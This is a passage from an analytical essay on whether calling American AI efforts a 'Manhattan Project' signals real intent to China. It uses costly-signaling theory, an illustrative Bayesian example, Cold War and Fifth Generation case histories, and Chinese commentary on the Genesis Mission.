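Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up, so it is weak evidence of intent. A peaceful government and an aggressive one can both say they want peace. Similarly, an official may call something a Manhattan Project because they are planning a crash program or because they want a headline.

A costly signal is an action that a state would be unlikely to take if it were bluffing. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they pay in advance, for example by mobilizing troops. They tie their hands when they create a penalty for backing down, usually by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but he acknowledges that real leaders sometimes do. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*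 (Slantchev 2005) shows that bluffing becomes possible once a model accounts for mobilization both costing money and improving the chance of winning. Buying computing power for AI has the same two effects.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds. Installment costs are fixed costs that a state will pay later, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are costs a state pays now but can at least partly recover if it follows through, as when it buys weapons for a war it then fights. Quek points out that a government announcing a new base sinks no costs until it builds the base.

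Fearon and Quek wrote about threats to fight. For AI, the equivalent of carrying out a threat is running the crash program. The table applies their categories to the parts of an announced American AI effort.

| Part of the announcement | Kind of signal | What a rival can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The Manhattan Project label | Cheap talk | Little, since an official who only wanted attention could use it |
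| A public deadline, such as the Genesis Mission's 270 days to attempt a working demonstration | Tied hands, but loosely | Failure would embarrass the administration, but the deadline concerns a science platform |
| Research money already spent | Sunk cost | The government wanted the research enough to pay for it |
| Budgets promised for later years | Installment cost | Only as much as Congress is likely to approve |
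| Controls on chip exports | Sunk and installment costs | Washington accepts lost American sales in order to slow a rival |
| Data centers that companies build | Sunk cost, which customers may repay | Less than their size suggests, since a company could build them just to make money |

The label would commit a president to a large program if voters punished presidents who promised a Manhattan Project and delivered something smaller, but there is little sign that they do. The House rejected the "New Manhattan Project" for energy in 2009, and politicians went on using the phrase. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that fear of punishment by voters played a crucial role in any of them.

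Quek also ran experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened war with Country Z over territory, and how much sending the threat had cost or would cost X on a scale from zero to ten. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a cost of two made the threat no more believable than a cost of zero, while a cost of ten made it much more believable. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at a cost of two. If officials react the same way, a small program would add little credibility to the Manhattan Project label. But the experiments used unnamed countries and an online sample, so they are weak evidence about how officials would judge countries they know.

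*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) uses over 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963 to compare Soviet and East German actions and statements, week by week, with the White House's judgments of Soviet resolve. Actions influenced those judgments much more than statements did, and private statements influenced them more than public ones.

Public statements were noisier, partly because there were so many. American monitors recorded more than 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin alone. A Chinese analyst following American talk about AI has a similar problem. But the study covers American readers in a military crisis, and Chinese readers of AI policy may weigh words differently.

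Rivals may pay more attention to words about AI because they have trouble measuring the technology itself. As the *Triple Risk* article notes, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. But outsiders can see data centers and public budgets, which are better evidence than the label.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should change a belief. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

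Suppose Chinese analysts sort American speakers into racers, who speak for a government that really intends to dominate through AI, and promoters, who want money, votes or attention. Before hearing anything, the analysts think there is a 30% chance that a given speaker is a racer. They expect 80% of racers and 60% of promoters to use the Manhattan Project label.

Out of 1,000 speakers, 300 would be racers, and 240 of those would use the label. Of the 700 promoters, 420 would use it. So 240 of the 660 speakers who use the label would be racers, or about 36%. Hearing the phrase raises the analysts' estimate that a speaker is a racer by only about six percentage points.

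If only 10% of promoters used the label, 70 of them would, along with the same 240 racers. The analysts' belief would then rise to about 77%, entirely because fewer promoters used the label.

| Share of promoters who use the label | Belief that a speaker who uses it is a racer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 30% |

The same rule is easier to apply to further evidence in the form of odds:

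new odds = old odds × (share of racers who show the sign ÷ share of promoters who show it)

After hearing the label, the analysts' odds that the speaker is a racer are 240 to 420, or 4 to 7. Now suppose they see a crash build-up of computing power, which they expect from 70% of racers and 10% of promoters. Because a racer is seven times as likely as a promoter to do this, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If they had seen the build-up without hearing the label, the probability would have been 75%. If they had heard the label, looked for a build-up and found none, it would have fallen to 16%, well below the 30% they started with.

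This assumes that, within each type, speakers who use the label are no more likely to build than those who don't. In practice the largest projects tend to get the grandest labels, so the label and the build-up are partly the same evidence, and a rival that has seen the build-up learns even less from the label.

The 80% figure could also be too high. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and a government that wanted to surprise its rivals might avoid the name. If only 40% of racers used the label and 60% of promoters did, hearing it should lower the analysts' estimate of the chance that the government is racing from 30% to about 22%.

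### How diluted the label is

American politicians used the Manhattan Project's prestige to promote other efforts long before they applied the name to AI. In 1971 President Richard Nixon called for a campaign against cancer with "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom". Congress increased research funding, but curing cancer was a set of scientific problems with no clear path to a solution, whereas building the bomb had one by 1942. A failed 2009 energy bill also invoked the project, and commentators have called for Manhattan Projects in cyber defense. None of these efforts came close to the original project's share of the economy.

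Promoters of past cancer and energy plans have used the label, but we don't know how often, because nobody has counted the plans whose sponsors did without it. A rough check is possible for AI. Of five prominent official statements since 2021 (the National Security Commission's report, the U.S.-China Commission's recommendation, Wright's remark, the AI Action Plan and the Genesis order), three invoked the Manhattan Project, and none came with a federal crash program on anything like the wartime scale. That matches the 60% in the example, but five statements are far too few to rely on, and the true share could easily be 30% or 80%.

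The count also classes all five as promotion, but a Chinese analyst would be trying to establish whether they are. An analyst who takes the Action Plan's talk of a race at face value, and thinks the companies are racing with the government's support, would not find the lack of a federal crash program reassuring.

Overuse weakens the label "Manhattan Project" only for readers who know its history. A reader in Beijing may know only the project that produced the bomb, and not the decades of failed efforts that an American reporter may remember by the same name.

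### Where the calculation can fail

The example assumes a single, calm reader who is uncertain about just one thing. A 2023 economic study by Acemoglu and a co-author traces conflict to uncertainty about a rival's aims, capabilities or beliefs, and to poor observation of its actions. When two sides meet repeatedly, they can learn about each other but can also fall into spirals and traps of conflict.

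A rival may act on a possibility that it considers unlikely. Suppose it would lose L by ignoring a real racer and waste C by responding to a mere promoter. Responding makes sense when the probability of facing a racer is above C ÷ (C + L). If being left behind is ten times as bad as a wasted response, the threshold is about 9%, so the rival would already be responding at 30%, before the label. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the label raises the probability only to 36%. The label changes the decision only when L is between about 1.75 and 2.33 times C. Real responses come in degrees, so a small rise in belief could still bring a small rise in spending.

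Race talk may have a larger effect through L, the cost of being left behind. Suppose a rival at first thinks the two costs are equal. It then hears that whoever loses the AI race loses permanently, and comes to believe that being left behind is three times as bad as a wasted response. Its threshold for responding falls from 50% to 25%, so it now responds even though it still puts the chance of facing a racer at 30%. It has accepted the American account of the stakes without learning anything about American intentions. Its own scientists could check that account, but they might agree with it.

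Intelligence services have professional reasons to prepare for the worst, but they may not pay close attention to slogans. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) reviews more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how American officials judged the Soviet Union and British officials judged Nazi Germany. Intelligence services relied mainly on military capabilities, which they had spent years learning to count. Political leaders relied more on vivid impressions, especially from meeting their opponents, and interpreted new evidence in light of their existing beliefs. By this account, an intelligence service would count chips and data centers, while the phrase "Manhattan Project" might stick in a leader's mind. The pattern may not hold in Beijing, because all the officials in the study worked for Western democracies. Records from other governments were too thin to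 include.

Some officials may repeat a rival's words without believing them. A 1903 British army memorandum compared the outcomes if Britain, Russia or both built railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and recommended that Britain extend its line. Jervis points out that the memorandum never considered that neither country might build. A Chinese ministry that wanted money for AI could similarly use the U.S.-China Commission's recommendation, as Sam Altman cited a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" when seeking American funds. The label could then raise spending even if no senior leader changed his mind about American intentions. The calculation would miss this effect because it treats a government as one person.

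Listeners can also take more from a comparison than the speaker intended. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of American decisions on Vietnam, argues that historical analogies help policymakers define a situation, assess the stakes and find a response, and then judge whether that response will succeed, whether it is moral and what dangers it carries. Khong found that officials who saw Vietnam as another Korea took from the comparison both a reason to intervene and a warning not to provoke China into entering the war.

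An American who says "Manhattan Project" may mean only that the government should hurry. But the project's history also includes an enemy thought to be building the same weapon, secrecy even from Congress, and the use of the weapon on a country that had none. A Chinese listener who thinks the comparison includes all of this has reason to fear the project's outcome as well as its speed. Hatz found that the nuclear comparison can make radical proposals seem legitimate enough to discuss. These could include proposals the speaker never had in mind.

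Politicians often choose these words for voters, but foreign governments hear them too. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) show in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second audience can change how a speaker deals with the first. A president may soften a speech because Beijing is listening, or ignore Beijing because an election is close. President Nixon gave his 1969 "silent majority" speech to win Americans' support for his Vietnam policy. Katagiri and Min recount that the North Vietnamese accused him of using it to undermine secret peace talks.

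Foreign governments can also dismiss a message meant for them as domestic politics. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show resolve to Moscow. Many Soviet leaders thought the alert was meant to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Even a drastic action can fail to show resolve if a rival expects it to be for domestic show, and a government that regularly uses crash-program language for domestic purposes makes that misreading more likely when it is serious.

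## What earlier announced and secret programs show

Theory doesn't settle whether a rival would respond to a label, but the records of some earlier programs show what rivals did. Germany and the United States kept their work on the atomic bomb secret, while Japan in 1981, the United States in 1983 and China in 2017 announced ambitious technology programs. In each case another country responded, sometimes to a program that barely existed.

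### The atomic bomb

Germany never announced a bomb program, but Allied scientists inferred one, mainly from what they knew of German science. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugees such as the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard knew how capable the scientists who stayed in Germany were. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, fear of a Nazi monopoly was the key motive for most of the scientists who pressed for an American crash program, including Szilard, Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi.

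The German effort stayed small after Hitler decided against a crash program in 1942, partly because Germany needed the raw materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans couldn't tell, because a large, well-hidden program would have looked the same from outside, and wrongly assuming that the program was small could have meant losing the war. The Bulletin argues that the scientists were right to push for the project given the evidence they had in 1942, but that better intelligence could have reduced the need for it.

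Better intelligence came late and changed little. In November 1944 an American mission following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos around then because Germany no longer seemed a threat, but almost no one else did. The United States had already built the plants, and its leaders had other uses in mind for the bomb.

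American secrecy about the atomic bomb seems to have succeeded against Germany. In August 1945 British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists hearing about Hiroshima, and several at first refused to believe the news. If the United States had announced its project in 1942, German leaders would have learned that their enemy expected to have a bomb in time to use it. Nobody knows whether they would have reconsidered, but this possibility is the strongest argument from the atomic case that an announcement can matter.

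Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, where interest in atomic weapons began before the United States had decided to build them. In February 1941 the Soviet physicist V. A. Maslov urged the defense commissar to organize work on military uses of atomic energy. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) opens by referring to the openly published research that had given him the idea, most of it from abroad.

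Szilard had tried to prevent this kind of leak. In 1939 he began asking other physicists to withhold fission results, and American journals later stopped printing them. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, noticed that nuclear articles had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to recommend a Soviet one, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

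The silence was informative because physicists normally publish as soon as they can. A frontier lab that published freely for years and then stopped would give a rival the same kind of clue. But the Soviets had other evidence besides Flyorov's letter. Their intelligence services had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project before the army released him from the front in 1943.

Some of the best Soviet sources were volunteers inside the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb in detail. Theodore Hall, an American who joined the laboratory at 18, also passed on design information, and later explained that he had feared an American monopoly. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American one. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* also credits a November 1945 interview with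 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr with supplying the missing information. That claim is weak, since the American government had published an official account of the project that August, and Bohr's answers went little beyond it.

Public language cannot explain Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, because the project was secret. It drew spies because it had secrets worth stealing. According to the Bulletin, without the American sprint the Soviets could not have stolen those secrets and built their own bomb so quickly. Even with good intelligence, Stalin ran only a modest program during the war. He ordered an all-out effort, under his security chief Lavrenty Beria, two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

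### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American answer

In October 1981 Japan announced a national project called Fifth Generation Computer Systems. *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982) describes its aim as highly innovative computers for the 1990s. The planners wanted machines for "knowledge information processing" rather than ordinary data processing. The phrase suggested AI but did not commit them to any particular performance.

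Many people abroad expected Japan's project to succeed. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, predicted in a 1983 book that it would largely do so and that the United States would fall behind in computing. According to *Project START*, an article in a computing journal, three Western programs began in response: ESPRIT in Europe, Alvey in Britain, and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an American research consortium.

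*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, documents the American side well. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, was among the most alarmed people it describes. When he learned of the Japanese plan, he recalled, "I got on the horn and started screaming." He wrote to the heads of computer companies. Partly in response, eighteen industry leaders met in Florida in early 1982 and later formed MCC, which spent $300 million over eight years.

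Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, was calmer. He thought Japan mainly wanted machine translation, because its language put it at a disadvantage with Western countries, and he came to believe the project posed no major threat. But the project gave him a rationale for new spending and what Roland and Shiman call "a potent political lever" for getting it. Their interviews date from the 1990s, after the Japanese project had fallen short, so Cooper may have remembered less alarm than he felt at the time. Cooper's boss at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, was worried.

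The idea for an American program came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and thought that chips, computer architecture and AI were all ready to advance after years of thin budgets. He suggested a large new effort to Cooper in the fall of 1981. Japan was unveiling its project just then, which Roland and Shiman call a coincidence. By September 1982, however, Kahn was citing Japan to justify the amount of money he wanted, between $648 million and $730 million over six years. He described AI as "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

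The resulting Strategic Computing Initiative, which Levin and Maas count as a crash program that started too early, received an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. It produced some useful technology but not the thinking machines it had promised. Japan's Fifth Generation project also fell short, ending after $400 million with many of its goals unmet, according to a 1992 news report reprinted by San José State University. The Japanese government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The United States spent two and a half times as much on Strategic Computing alone as Japan spent on the project that had helped to justify it.

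Company leaders and officials were reacting to an announcement in 1982 and 1983, since Japanese engineers had barely started work. They took it seriously partly because Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade. The same plan from a country without that success would probably have caused much less alarm. Japan was also an ally, so its project was mainly an economic threat. The case shows that an announcement can lead a rival to spend more even when the official asking for the money doesn't find it very frightening.

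### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Cooper also claimed to have named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defense program that critics called Star Wars. In a speech on March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on the scientists who had given the country nuclear weapons to make those weapons obsolete, with defenses that would destroy ballistic missiles before they reached American soil. The administration did not formally establish the program until January 1984, so for nine months the Soviet Union had little to react to except the speech.

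Historians long knew little about what Soviet officials thought of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). According to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, writers on SDI relied almost exclusively on American sources. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet decisions from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry at Communist Party headquarters.

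Soviet leaders condemned the speech at once. They knew a defense was unlikely to stop thousands of warheads arriving together. But if the United States attacked first and destroyed most Soviet missiles, it might stop the few that remained, leaving the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. The United States was also modernizing its nuclear forces and preparing to station missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet territory with very little warning. To Soviet leaders, all this looked like a coordinated attempt to change the nuclear balance.

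Soviet defense planners carried on much as before. In August 1983 Moscow proposed a treaty banning space weapons and stopped testing anti-satellite weapons, but Podvig traces both steps mainly to earlier efforts. Kataev's notes cover about 20 meetings of the Military Industrial Commission from the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could not link any of the subjects discussed to Reagan's initiative.

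The Soviet Union responded much faster to a weapons test. In November 1984 the United States ran its second test of a missile that a fighter aircraft could launch at satellites. Two weeks later the Soviet leadership approved a similar weapon, called Kontakt, for its MiG-31 fighter. Podvig considers the decision a direct response to the American weapon, which was not part of SDI.

The main response to SDI itself came in July 1985, when the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs, one for ground-based missile defense and the other mostly for space weapons. The technical case for copying the Americans was poor, since a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. But the defense industry wanted the work, and officials who feared that missile defenses would be destabilizing had no alternative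 plan. Most of the projects already existed. Industry officials even put the Mir space station into one of the programs, probably to make its funding more secure.

Soviet design bureaus used SDI much as Cooper had used the Fifth Generation. Podvig concludes that SDI mostly strengthened people in the Soviet Union who benefited from continuing the arms race.

Soviet policy changed after Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and failed to agree on limits to SDI. Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American defense. Engineers proposed better decoys, missiles that would finish their boost phase sooner to leave less time to shoot them down, and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. One design put eight second stages on a single heavy missile so that defenders would face many targets early in its flight. Most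 of the ideas used proven technology and were fairly cheap.

Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions. In 1987 they dropped their objections to SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. They had also begun to see their own space weapons as an obstacle. That February, officials canceled the weapons-related experiments planned for Skif-DM, a large test spacecraft from a laser weapon program. The spacecraft launched in May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error.

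Podvig found no evidence that SDI added substantially to Soviet military spending, since the expensive projects predated it and many others stayed on paper. This weakens the popular view that SDI helped win the Cold War by forcing the Soviet Union into a contest it couldn't afford. One lasting result of SDI was a gliding warhead designed to get past missile defenses, which Soviet engineers tested twice in 1990 and Russia tested again in 2004 in response to newer American defenses.

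Kataev's papers are better evidence of what officials ordered than of what Soviet leaders privately feared. Still, Soviet leaders protested within days but took more than two years to approve a large program, by which time the United States had a working SDI organization. An American who judged Soviet plans by the public protests of 1983 would have overestimated how much those plans had changed.

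### China's 2017 AI plan

China's plan was itself partly a response to a foreign company's demonstration of AI. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Two professors who advised on the plan called this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Ding (2018) repeats their remark in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* and calls the match a turning point in China's view of AI.

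The State Council released the plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025. By 2030 it was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. The planners hoped to use AI in medicine, pensions, city management and the courts, and for national defense and "social stability". They also admitted that China lacked major original results and high-end chips.

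American accounts of the plan quickly became more alarming than the plan. Axios quoted the 2030 goal accurately, but headlined its article *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). That November Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, described the plan to defense specialists in Washington, saying that by 2025 "they will be better than us" and by 2030 "they will dominate ..." (transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017).

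Schmidt's summary left out the word "some" from the 2025 goal and replaced leadership with dominance. The United States does not appear in any of the goals for the three dates. The Washington Examiner's headline about his speech attributed the ambition to "China's military", though Schmidt was describing the government's strategy for industry.

Schmidt wanted the United States to respond as it had to Sputnik, with more money for research, and to make immigration easier for AI scientists. He would accept either fear of a rival or pride in leading as the motive. "I don't care how we get there," he said. According to MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), senior officers and founders of AI companies in the United States also cited China's AI plan to argue that the country was falling behind in a new "space race".

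Specialists who read the Chinese text were less alarmed, to varying degrees. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) gives readings by the people who translated the plan. Rogier Creemers wrote that it was "not a moonshot", because the moon program had one clear objective and this was a long wish list, with some phrases included only to keep different parts of the bureaucracy happy. He thought it wrong to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, but he expected the government to put considerable resources into it. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the science ministry trying to stay relevant in a field that private companies were leading.

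Elsa Kania was more worried. She saw the plan as a detailed, well-funded agenda that might let China surpass the United States, and she saw in it a strategy for sharing advances between civilian and military users. A careful reader could therefore still find the plan threatening.

Much of the plan's public ambition was aimed at Chinese officials. MacroPolo later described the 2030 goal as a signal to mayors, university presidents and others who would have to carry it out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beijing’s AI Strategy* notes that such plans often show lower officials what the leadership values, and that this one contained few concrete steps. Tianjin had already announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry a month before the plan came out.

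The plan was also a poor guide to China's strength at the time. Ding estimated each country's share of the world's AI capability from its chips, data, research and companies. His index, which he called a first cut, gave China 17 points and the United States 33, at a time when American leaders were hearing that they were about to lose. A 2019 report from CNAS, the think tank that had hosted Schmidt's speech, found a large gap between American commentary on Chinese AI and the facts. It also found that Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders did believe that AI was critical to future military and economic power. Americans therefore had more reason to be alarmed by China's aims than by its abilities.

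It's harder to say how the plan's wording affected American policy. The national commission that Schmidt later chaired cited China's "plans, resources and progress" together, and five years passed between the plan and the chip controls of October 2022. In that time the two countries fought a trade war, Washington attacked another Chinese industrial program, Made in China 2025, and Chinese AI companies became more capable. The wording probably explains much of the early alarm, but it can be at most one of several causes of the government's later actions.

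### Comparing the cases

The table gives the atomic bomb two rows because the Allies misjudged a German program while Soviet spies were learning about an American one.

| Program | Public or secret | What the rival believed | What the rival did | Words or substance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic research, 1939–45 | Secret | Germany might get a bomb first | Built the first bombs | Neither: fear based on Germany's scientific record |
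| American atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Secret | The West was building a bomb | Spied, then launched an all-out program after Hiroshima | Substance |
| Japan's Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Announced at the start | Japan might overtake American computing, though DARPA's director doubted it | Formed MCC and funded Strategic Computing | Largely words, which Japan's success in memory chips made believable |
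| American SDI, from 1983 | Announced before the program existed | It could make an American first strike safer, but by 1987 cheap countermeasures seemed sufficient | Protested at once, funded research in 1985, planned countermeasures in 1987 | Words for the protests; mostly substance and industry lobbying for the rest |
| China's AI plan, from 2017 | Published in full | China was bidding for dominance | Called for more spending, later restricted chip exports | Words for much of the early alarm; unclear for later policy |

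The Fifth Generation and SDI come closest to showing the effect of an announcement apart from the effect of the program itself, because each was announced before there was much of a program. American officials soon used the Japanese announcement to get money, whereas Soviet planners did little about Reagan's speech for more than a year. One possible reason is that Kahn already had a proposal and needed only a justification for it, while Soviet industry took until 1985 to put together its own proposal.

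These cases are too few to show how often announcements provoke rivals. They are also famous partly because other governments responded, since a program that foreign governments ignored would leave historians little to study. None of the foreign programs in the table carried the Manhattan Project label. Reagan came close to using it when he appealed to the scientists who had built nuclear weapons. Historians can read Soviet and American files from the 1980s, but Chinese records on the 2017 plan remain closed, so specialists must judge its purpose largely from the published text and how officials carried it out.

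## How Chinese officials, analysts and state media read American crash-program language

The evidence for Chinese reactions to American labels is again public commentary and later policy. Writers who have discussed the Manhattan Project comparison disagree about it. An industry expert presented the American proposal as a lesson for other countries, researchers at Fudan University thought the comparison fair, and other analysts dismissed it as a slogan. Most of these writers work for state institutions, and several wrote in English for foreign readers. Their articles show what Chinese experts can say in public, which may differ from what they tell a ministry.

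### An example for other countries

About six weeks after the U.S.-China Commission proposed its Manhattan Project-like program, Global Times ran an article on it, *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024). Global Times is a state newspaper that belongs to People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, and publishes its English edition for foreigners. The article's author was an expert at the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

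The headline accuses the United States of clinging to dominance, but much of the article reads like advice. The author wrote that governments should treat technology as a strategic priority, make long-term plans with companies, and concentrate resources on major problems. In the author's words, the American proposal "serves as a call to action for other nations" to do so.

The author also mistook a recommendation, on which Congress had not acted, for something closer to a decision. The article credits the United States with making AI a cornerstone of national strategy "through this initiative" and predicts more research money and dedicated funds, though it concedes that the prospects are unclear. As with the Washington Times story, the label reached the author without the details. The author relied on a Reuters report and did not mention the contracting authority at the core of the proposal.

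American crash-program language mostly gave the CCID expert an argument for something Chinese industrial planners already favored. CCID advises the industry ministry, so it has an interest in the state directing more resources to industry. Robert Kahn used Japan's Fifth Generation project in much the same way at DARPA, but he was writing to the people who controlled his budget. The CCID expert wrote in English, in a newspaper that Chinese budget officials have little reason to read, and did not propose that China race to AGI.

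### A national mobilization

In January 2026 a group at Fudan University, a state university in Shanghai, called the Genesis Mission "a nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project" (Xin, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *National Mobilization for the AI Era*). Xin Yanyan and Yao Xu help run the university's AI governance center and hold academic posts there.

Xin and colleagues judged Genesis by its "policy intensity and organizational scale" rather than its funding. Their English summary gives no budget, and President Trump's order did not contain one. In the summary, they accept the official comparison almost entirely and read it as a sign of American urgency and ambition. But they expected Genesis to change how Americans do research and, through that, the competition in technology. They did not describe it as a weapon or a bid for superintelligence.

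### A slogan

Li Yan directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank that foreign specialists generally describe as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Two weeks after Trump signed the Genesis order, Li wrote on a Hong Kong foundation's website that the Manhattan Project comparison was "little more than a political rallying point" (*America's Genesis Mission*, 2025).

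Li argued that the bomb project had one physical goal in a closed wartime world, while many different groups are developing AI in unpredictable directions. Chinese firms had improved their algorithms despite chip restrictions, which Li took as proof that concentrating computing power in one national platform would not decide the contest. Li also listed practical obstacles. The administration was cutting federal research funding while betting on AI, the power grid was old, and agencies, universities and technology companies would all have to share data and intellectual property.

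Li, an analyst with links to the intelligence service, thus judged the label against budgets and power supply, much as Yarhi-Milo found that Western intelligence services relied on capabilities during the Cold War. Li took the order's talk of competition more seriously than its comparison with the bomb. Although the order names no country, Li wrote, its urgency is "clearly aimed at challenges from China". Li also claimed that the order acknowledged American science was lagging behind China's, which is hard to square with an order that names no country.

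In December 2025 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, carried a harsher opinion piece, Zhang Zhipeng's *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*. Zhang based the argument on the text of the order. In the 1940s the federal government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents, whereas the Genesis order tells the energy secretary to secure access to company-owned data and write policies on who will own the resulting inventions. Zhang concluded that the American state had gone from owner to "mere tenant", and called the mission an "unfunded mandate" because the order depended on money that Congress had yet to provide.

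ChinaTechNews presented the scholar Jiang Yuhao as attacking Trump's September 2026 order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", but the Chinese original gives weaker support for that reading. Wenhua Zongheng (文化纵横), a Beijing journal of ideas, republished Jiang's essay online as *特朗普用"超级智能"取代"人工智能", 难掩AI发展最尴尬的三个真相* (2026). The headline and part of the editors' introduction are about the order, but Jiang's argument is about why AI has yet to raise productivity outside the technology sector, why it does poorly at work that depends on unwritten know-how, and why a few large firms steer it toward replacing workers. Jiang finds the productivity problem in China as well as the United States, and it does not depend on what Washington calls the technology.

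The editors' introduction is the better evidence of how Chinese readers took the new name. The editors reported that many analysts thought Trump wanted to advance federal AI legislation and bring the states' differing rules under Washington's control. They also mentioned that month's agreement on a US-China AI dialogue and the companies' voluntary safety commitments. They gave no sign of thinking that the United States had decided to build superintelligence. The journal explained the new name, on its face the most alarming of the American labels, to Chinese readers as domestic regulatory politics.

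| Reading | Author's institution | American label | Basis for the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example to follow: Global Times | Institute under the industry ministry | The Commission's Manhattan Project | A press report of the proposal |
| National mobilization: Xin and colleagues | State university | Genesis as a Manhattan Project | The order's scope and organization |
| Slogan, on an order aimed at China: Li | Think tank linked to state security | Genesis as a Manhattan Project | Research cuts, power supply, coordination problems |
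| Slogan that hides a weak state: Zhang Zhipeng | Newspaper opinion page | Genesis as a Manhattan Project | The order's terms on money, data and patents |
| Domestic regulation: 文化纵横 | Journal of ideas | "Super Intelligence" | Other analysts' views |

Three of these writers discussed the same label for the same program within about two months of its launch and reached opposite conclusions. Experts could read it as a sign of mobilization or of weakness, so they could learn little from the label by itself. Those who called it a slogan had looked for money and control, the kind of evidence that signaling theory recommends, and found little of either.

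Chinese writers also describe American AI policy without using the "Manhattan Project" label. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理*, a long survey of world AI published in September 2026, argues that Washington now treats AI as a tool of national security and has abandoned its old hands-off approach. Zhou cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's talks with leading companies about placing roughly 5% of their shares in a vehicle the government would choose, the $500 billion Stargate data center plan, and foreign press reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. Zhou adds that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and sees this as a sign of deep conflict inside the American government over who controls AI.

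Zhou treats Stargate as a government effort, although OpenAI and its corporate partners lead it. Kot's work on dual-use technology would predict this confusion when a rival believes that private firms serve the state. Zhou's other examples, the talks about company shares and the reported military use of AI, would worry a foreign reader even if nobody had mentioned the Manhattan Project.

### Chinese plans after November 2024

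If the label influenced Beijing, the effect should appear in national plans written after the Commission's November 2024 report. An account from just before the report helps establish the starting point. In a comment reprinted by the Obsolete Newsletter, the writer Gwern summarizes what the physicist Steve Hsu said about his meetings with investors, researchers and government contacts in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. His contacts felt a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up within a few years of any American breakthrough and then make more money from it. This is a secondhand summary of private conversations, but Hsu had long argued that Chinese science would overtake the West's, so he had no obvious reason to play down Chinese ambition.

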